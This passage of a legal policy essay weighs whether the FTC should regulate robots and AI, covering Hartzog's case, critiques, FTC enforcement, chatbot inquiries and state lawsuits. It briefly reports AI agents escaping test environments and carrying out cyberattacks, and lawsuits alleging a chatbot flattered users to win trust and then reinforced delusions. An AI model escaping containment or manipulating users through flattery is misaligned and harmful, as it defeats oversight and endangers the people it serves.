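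King and colleagues reply that the companies describe a benefit to everyone but leave out the risks, so users cannot judge whether the exchange is good for them. The exemption for business customers strengthens this reply, because companies that can do without the chats of customers with lawyers and bargaining power do not need every conversation. Anthropic also competed with the other five for years while training only on the chats of people who had agreed.

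Anthropic's later reversal can support either side, because it suggests the company considered the extra data worth having. Neither the policies nor the study shows how much chat data improves a model, or how much of that improvement would remain if companies had to ask users first. Without such figures, the developers' argument supports collecting some chats more clearly than collecting them by default.

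### What King has asked lawmakers to do

In November 2025 King testified before a House subcommittee about the risks of chatbots. Her main request on data was that developers not enroll users in model training automatically. If users agree to it, she wanted developers to remove personal information from their chats and leave out whole conversations on sensitive subjects such as health. She also asked for temporary chats on every platform and for safety requirements in chatbot design, possibly including limits on how long and how often people can chat. Finally, she asked for standard public reports on privacy and safety, including harms that users describe, and for vetted researchers to have access to training data.

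King and Saade's April 2026 brief concentrates on keeping personal data out of training because the data is hard to remove or filter afterwards. The only certain way to remove someone's data from a finished model is to retrain the model without it, which is extremely expensive. Filters on a model's answers can block predictable items such as Social Security numbers, but they work poorly for something as dependent on context as mental health. The brief repeats the call for explicit agreement and urges Congress to limit what companies may collect. It also notes that the FTC could demand the deletion of a model if its developer had used chats in ways it did not specify when collecting them.

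According to Schneier on Security's *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026), Daniel Solove, Hartzog's co-author on the FTC's common law, argues that giving people control over their data is not an effective way to regulate privacy, and that the law should instead hold companies responsible for their conduct. This is a problem for King's proposal on training, because a company forced to ask permission has an incentive to ask in a way that gets a yes, as her own work on dark patterns shows.

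Her proposals would require developers to remove personal information even from the chats of people who agreed, so they do not depend on choice alone. She has also looked for ways to make choosing easier. In *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI*, an August 2026 brief, Gueorguieva, King and colleagues praised a California website where residents can tell every registered broker to delete their data with a single request. More than 300,000 people had used it within months of its January launch. The brief also reports that 32 brokers sell data to developers of generative AI, so a person who never uses a chatbot may still have reason to refuse.

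*Designing Loyalty*, from the same month, is closer to Solove's position. It concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel on a user's behalf. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to place a duty of loyalty on the companies behind them, similar to the duty a lawyer owes a client. A company could use what its agent learns to carry out the user's instructions, but would need informed consent for any other use, including model training. The duty would apply only when an agent acts with authority the user has delegated to it, so it would not protect someone who only talks to a chatbot about an illness.

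## Should the FTC lead, and what has it done about AI?

By 2015, several federal agencies regulated some kinds of robot. The Federal Aviation Administration was writing rules for drones, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversaw implants and surgical robots, and the highway safety regulator had published a plan for self-driving cars. Hartzog saw that no agency had taken charge of consumer robots and argued that the FTC should. He hoped, among other things, that its leadership would keep Congress from passing hasty and burdensome laws.

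### Hartzog's case

Much of his argument is that the law already exists. The FTC had filed thousands of complaints in industries from funerals to jewelry, so a robot company could look up how the agency treats exaggerated claims or paid endorsements.

He also approved of the FTC's restraint with new technology, as in the early years of the commercial internet. But he thought a robot company that lied about its product should face ordinary enforcement from the start. For problems specific to robots, such as emotional attachment, he preferred disclosure to prohibitions and individual cases to general rules. He wanted the agency to hold public events and publish reports before it brought many cases.

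Another attraction of the FTC was its deference to industry standards, which can change without a new statute. In data security, the agency looks to such standards for guidance on whether a company's precautions are reasonable. Hartzog cites an analysis that inferred 72 expected practices from the FTC's complaints and found 66 of them in a single government catalogue of security controls. But nobody had written a comparable standard for how a robot may use its owner's affection. Hartzog concedes that deference fails where no standard exists or where the standard protects people poorly.

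He wanted the FTC to work with other agencies. It had cooperated with the FDA on food and drug advertising for more than forty years, and he expected similar arrangements for robots.

Hartzog's weakest premise is that the FTC's small caseload, ten to fifteen privacy complaints a year, gives the robot industry room to grow while consumers learn what to expect. With so few complaints, most companies that mislead or harm people never face one. Consumers may also learn what to expect by losing money, as buyers of the Vector robot did.

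A penalty that is rarely imposed deters companies only if it is large. Suppose a practice earns a company $1 million and has a one in a hundred chance of drawing a complaint. The penalty would have to exceed $100 million to make the practice unprofitable on average. Yet the FTC generally cannot seek a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5 alone. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its usual route to federal court to recover consumers' money.

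Hartzog's work with Solove suggests that one case can change what many companies do if lawyers treat each FTC complaint as a precedent. This is plausible for a false advertisement, which a lawyer can easily recognize, but less so for a start-up without a privacy lawyer or a manipulative tactic that users rarely complain about. A shortage of FTC staff protects harmful companies as well as innovative ones, so it is a poor way to decide which conduct to tolerate.

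Ryan Calo had proposed a new Federal Robotics Commission instead. It would initially only have advised other bodies, including the Department of Transportation on driverless cars and eventually the FTC on consumer products. Calo feared that agencies working separately would make bad decisions and learn slowly. His proposal is compatible with Hartzog's because the commission would have had expertise without the power to punish companies, which the FTC has, though the FTC must cover almost the whole economy. Hartzog thought the commission could help agencies coordinate, but Congress has not created it.

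### Kaminski's objections

Margot Kaminski reviewed the article in *Who Regulates the Robots?* (2015) for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews recent legal scholarship. She recommended it as a guide to FTC law but found its view of the agency "a little too rosy". Her main criticism is that anyone who asks which agency should handle robots' consumer protection problems will choose the consumer protection agency, while someone who asks about injuries or intellectual property would look elsewhere. This criticism undermines any claim that the FTC is the best regulator of robots in general. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim, which Kaminski accepts, that the FTC can handle deceptive sales and poor data security.

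She also objects that the FTC protects a robot's buyer but not a visitor it records. The spyware cases suggest that this reading is too narrow, because the people CyberSpy's customers monitored had bought nothing from the company. The FTC can treat hidden surveillance of a third party as an unfair practice. Still, a visitor has no contract with the manufacturer and may never learn of the recording, so the FTC is less likely to receive a complaint.

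Free speech law creates a different problem for disclosure, the tool Hartzog would use first. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, and since 1985 the Supreme Court has allowed the government to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures that prevent deception. A rule that a robot must reveal its human operator would probably meet that test. A company would have a better case against a rule requiring its robot to say that its cute face is a tool for extracting information, because the company could dispute that description.

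Kaminski warned that the Wyndham case could weaken the FTC's authority over data security. She called the appeal pending, although the Third Circuit had ruled in August 2015, a month before her review appeared. Hackers had broken into the hotel company's systems three times and obtained payment information from more than 619,000 customers. The court held that the FTC could treat inadequate security as unfair and that the statute had given Wyndham fair notice. But the judges thought the agency's settlements offered little guidance on what the law requires and considered its complaints more useful. Their view of the settlements weakens the comparison with common law.

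In 2018 the FTC lost a case against LabMD, a medical laboratory where file-sharing software had exposed the records of about 9,300 patients. The Eleventh Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that the lab's carelessness was unfair, but threw out the FTC's order because it required a reasonable security program without specifying which acts LabMD had to stop. The FTC kept its authority but had to write more precise orders, so it became harder to require in general terms the security procedures that Hartzog recommended.

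### What the FTC has done since 2015

Stanford CIS's *Our Bots, Ourselves* quotes Hartzog and Danielle Citron describing one case as the FTC's first complaint over "bots designed to actively deceive consumers". They almost certainly meant the 2016 case against Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. That case closely matches what Hartzog calls scambots, and several later cases also correspond to problems he or King identified.

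| Company and year | Conduct the FTC alleged | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley Madison, 2016 | Fake profiles of women lured men into paying | Deception; unfairness for poor data security | About $1.6 million paid to the FTC and states |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photo app misled users about facial recognition and deletion | Deception | Model deletion order |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | App collected children's data without parental consent | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | Model deletion order and $1.5 million penalty |
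| Rite Aid, 2023 | Facial recognition wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Unfairness; violation of an earlier order | Five-year ban and model deletion order |
| DoNotPay, 2024 | Company sold an untested "robot lawyer" | Deception | $193,000 payment |
| Rytr, 2024 | Writing tool could produce fake reviews | Unfairness; supplying the means to deceive | Order, which the FTC set aside in 2025 |
| Apitor, 2025 | Robot toy's app let another company collect children's locations | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | $500,000 penalty, suspended because Apitor could not pay |
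| Amazon, 2025 | Dark patterns enrolled people in Prime and obstructed cancellation | Unfairness; Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act | $2.5 billion settlement |

A model deletion order requires a company to delete wrongly obtained data and the models or algorithms built from it. Everalbum paid no penalty, but it lost the facial recognition technology it had developed from users' photos. If it had been required to delete only the photos, it could have kept most of what it had gained from them. A model deletion order also requires a specific act, so it fits the LabMD ruling better than an order to maintain reasonable security does.

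Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all settled, however, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that fought it. Their models were small compared with those behind a major chatbot. A developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model would have a strong incentive to resist, and might argue that deletion was out of proportion to the wrong.

The Rite Aid case gave the FTC a precedent on automated decisions that Hartzog did not have in 2015. The pharmacy chain's system alerted employees to supposed shoplifters, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused people because of false matches. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black or Asian neighborhoods. The FTC called the practice unfair because Rite Aid had not taken reasonable precautions against these errors. The case protected shoppers who had not bought the technology,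 which is another reason to doubt that Section 5 covers only a product's buyers.

Most of the agency's AI cases have been simpler. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) observed in a comment to the FTC that recent complaints have involved deceptive claims about AI. DoNotPay was one of five cases the agency announced together in September 2024. Three of the others concerned promises that AI would help people earn money from online stores.

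The FTC went further in the fifth case, arguing that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive, though it did not accuse the company of posting fake reviews itself. It had used the same theory against DesignerWare. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the agency set the order aside, about a year after making it final. It concluded that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. The reversal makes the theory a less promising way to pursue a firm that sells manipulative software to robot makers.

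The Amazon case shows that the FTC can obtain large sanctions against dark patterns that cost consumers money. Amazon internally called its cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to provide a clear button for declining Prime. But the penalty depended on the 2010 Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which regulates online subscriptions, and the penalties against WW and Apitor depended on the children's privacy law. Hartzog was right that the FTC could act without a new robot statute, but its strongest financial sanctions came from narrower laws that Congress had added to Section 5. None of these cases settles whether a company may exploit a user's affection, or whether a dark pattern that harms only people's privacy is unfair.

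### Chatbots and the FTC in 2026

The FTC began to examine affection directly in September 2025, when it opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It noted that chatbots designed to communicate like a friend may lead children and teenagers to trust and form relationships with them. The FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The orders demanded information for a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

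The report had not come out nine months later, when Ferguson discussed it in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026). He expected it to guide lawmakers and the agency's enforcement. He said he had chosen only a few companies because he did not want it to describe an industry that had already changed. Hartzog had recommended this kind of investigation before enforcement, but companies continued to sell companion chatbots while the FTC studied them.

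A second investigation, opened in the summer of 2026, could lead to enforcement sooner. The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. The day before the FTC's confirmation, industry leaders had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

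On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than fifty pages each. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency could use them to compare the companies' safety claims with what happened, as in an ordinary deception case. But a company or person whose website an AI agent attacked may never have seen those claims. The FTC would probably need an unfairness theory in those cases, and would have to show that the harm falls on consumers.

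In July 2026, after a 2-0 vote, the FTC also published a proposed policy statement on how AI systems answer questions. A December 2025 executive order had directed the agency to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". Under the proposed statement, a company would be acting deceptively if it steered its system toward undisclosed ideological goals that users do not expect. The statement also suggests that Section 5 overrides Colorado's AI law where the two conflict. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that Colorado has since revised the law.

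Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* describes the theory as covering "ideological or other objectives", so it could apply to a chatbot that secretly favors a sponsor's products, which would be a nudgebot in Hartzog's sense. However, a company could probably comply by clearly disclosing the steering, so the policy would share the weakness of notice and consent. The theory is also largely untested. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and that the real one concerns ordinary false claims about a product.

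The digital rights group EFF (2026) opposes the statement over free speech concerns similar to Kaminski's. It argues that the FTC would become the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that the proposed disclaimers would make the First Amendment problem worse. The International Center for Law & Economics doubts that the major AI companies have made the promises a deception case would require. It also argues that state AI laws generally do not create the necessary conflict with the FTC Act, because companies can obey both. This second objection is strong, because a company can often follow a state law and tell users how doing so affects the answers. The statement is still a proposal, and it would not bind the courts even if adopted.

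The FTC is now also less independent of the president. When Congress created the agency in 1914, it allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter in March 2025 without citing any of these grounds, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the firing by six votes to three. The Court found the restriction unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 precedent, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026).

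Hartzog recommended the FTC partly because it avoided "dramatic regulatory lurches". A president who can replace commissioners at will can change the agency's priorities much faster, and a company under investigation may reasonably wait for the next election. This makes the steady, case-by-case development that Hartzog described harder to count on, though the Rytr reversal shows that policy could change quickly even before the ruling. Greater presidential control need not mean weaker enforcement, since the same administration that promoted AI innovation also subpoenaed two leading AI companies.

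### The states move first

States have gone further than the FTC on chatbots. By June 2026 at least seven had restricted how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex (2026). In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August and warned that conflicting rules would make compliance harder without protecting children well.

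State attorneys general can also act under general consumer protection laws, many of which resemble Section 5. Florida sued OpenAI in June. On October 14, the day of the FTC's subpoenas, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the eight complaints allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders.

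These suits resemble Hartzog's example of the pleading vacuum cleaner more than any of the FTC cases above do, because they treat the emotional bond as part of the wrong. They also allege much more serious injuries than an unwanted purchase. The states still have to prove that ChatGPT's design caused those injuries. If they succeed, the reasoning Hartzog drew from FTC law could shape the industry even though the FTC did not lead. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, which gives companies reason to take such suits seriously.

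### Hartzog's later views

Hartzog no longer recommends a light touch for AI. Testifying before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2023, he said that transparency requirements, bias mitigation and ethical principles were necessary but not sufficient. He asked for duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, and for firm prohibitions on the most dangerous systems. He also urged senators to reject the idea that AI is inevitable. In *Two AI Truths and a Lie* (2024), he argued that AI companies will take all the data they can, that people will get used to it, and that it is a lie to say this will happen for people's benefit.

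In 2015 he wanted disclosure first and hoped that having the FTC lead would prevent hasty legislation, but by 2023 he was asking Congress for binding rules. The subjects differ somewhat, since the article was about robots that people choose to buy, while the testimony also covered systems that employers and governments use on people who have no choice. He could still want the FTC to police deceptive robot vacuums, but he no longer treats its existing powers as enough for AI as a whole.
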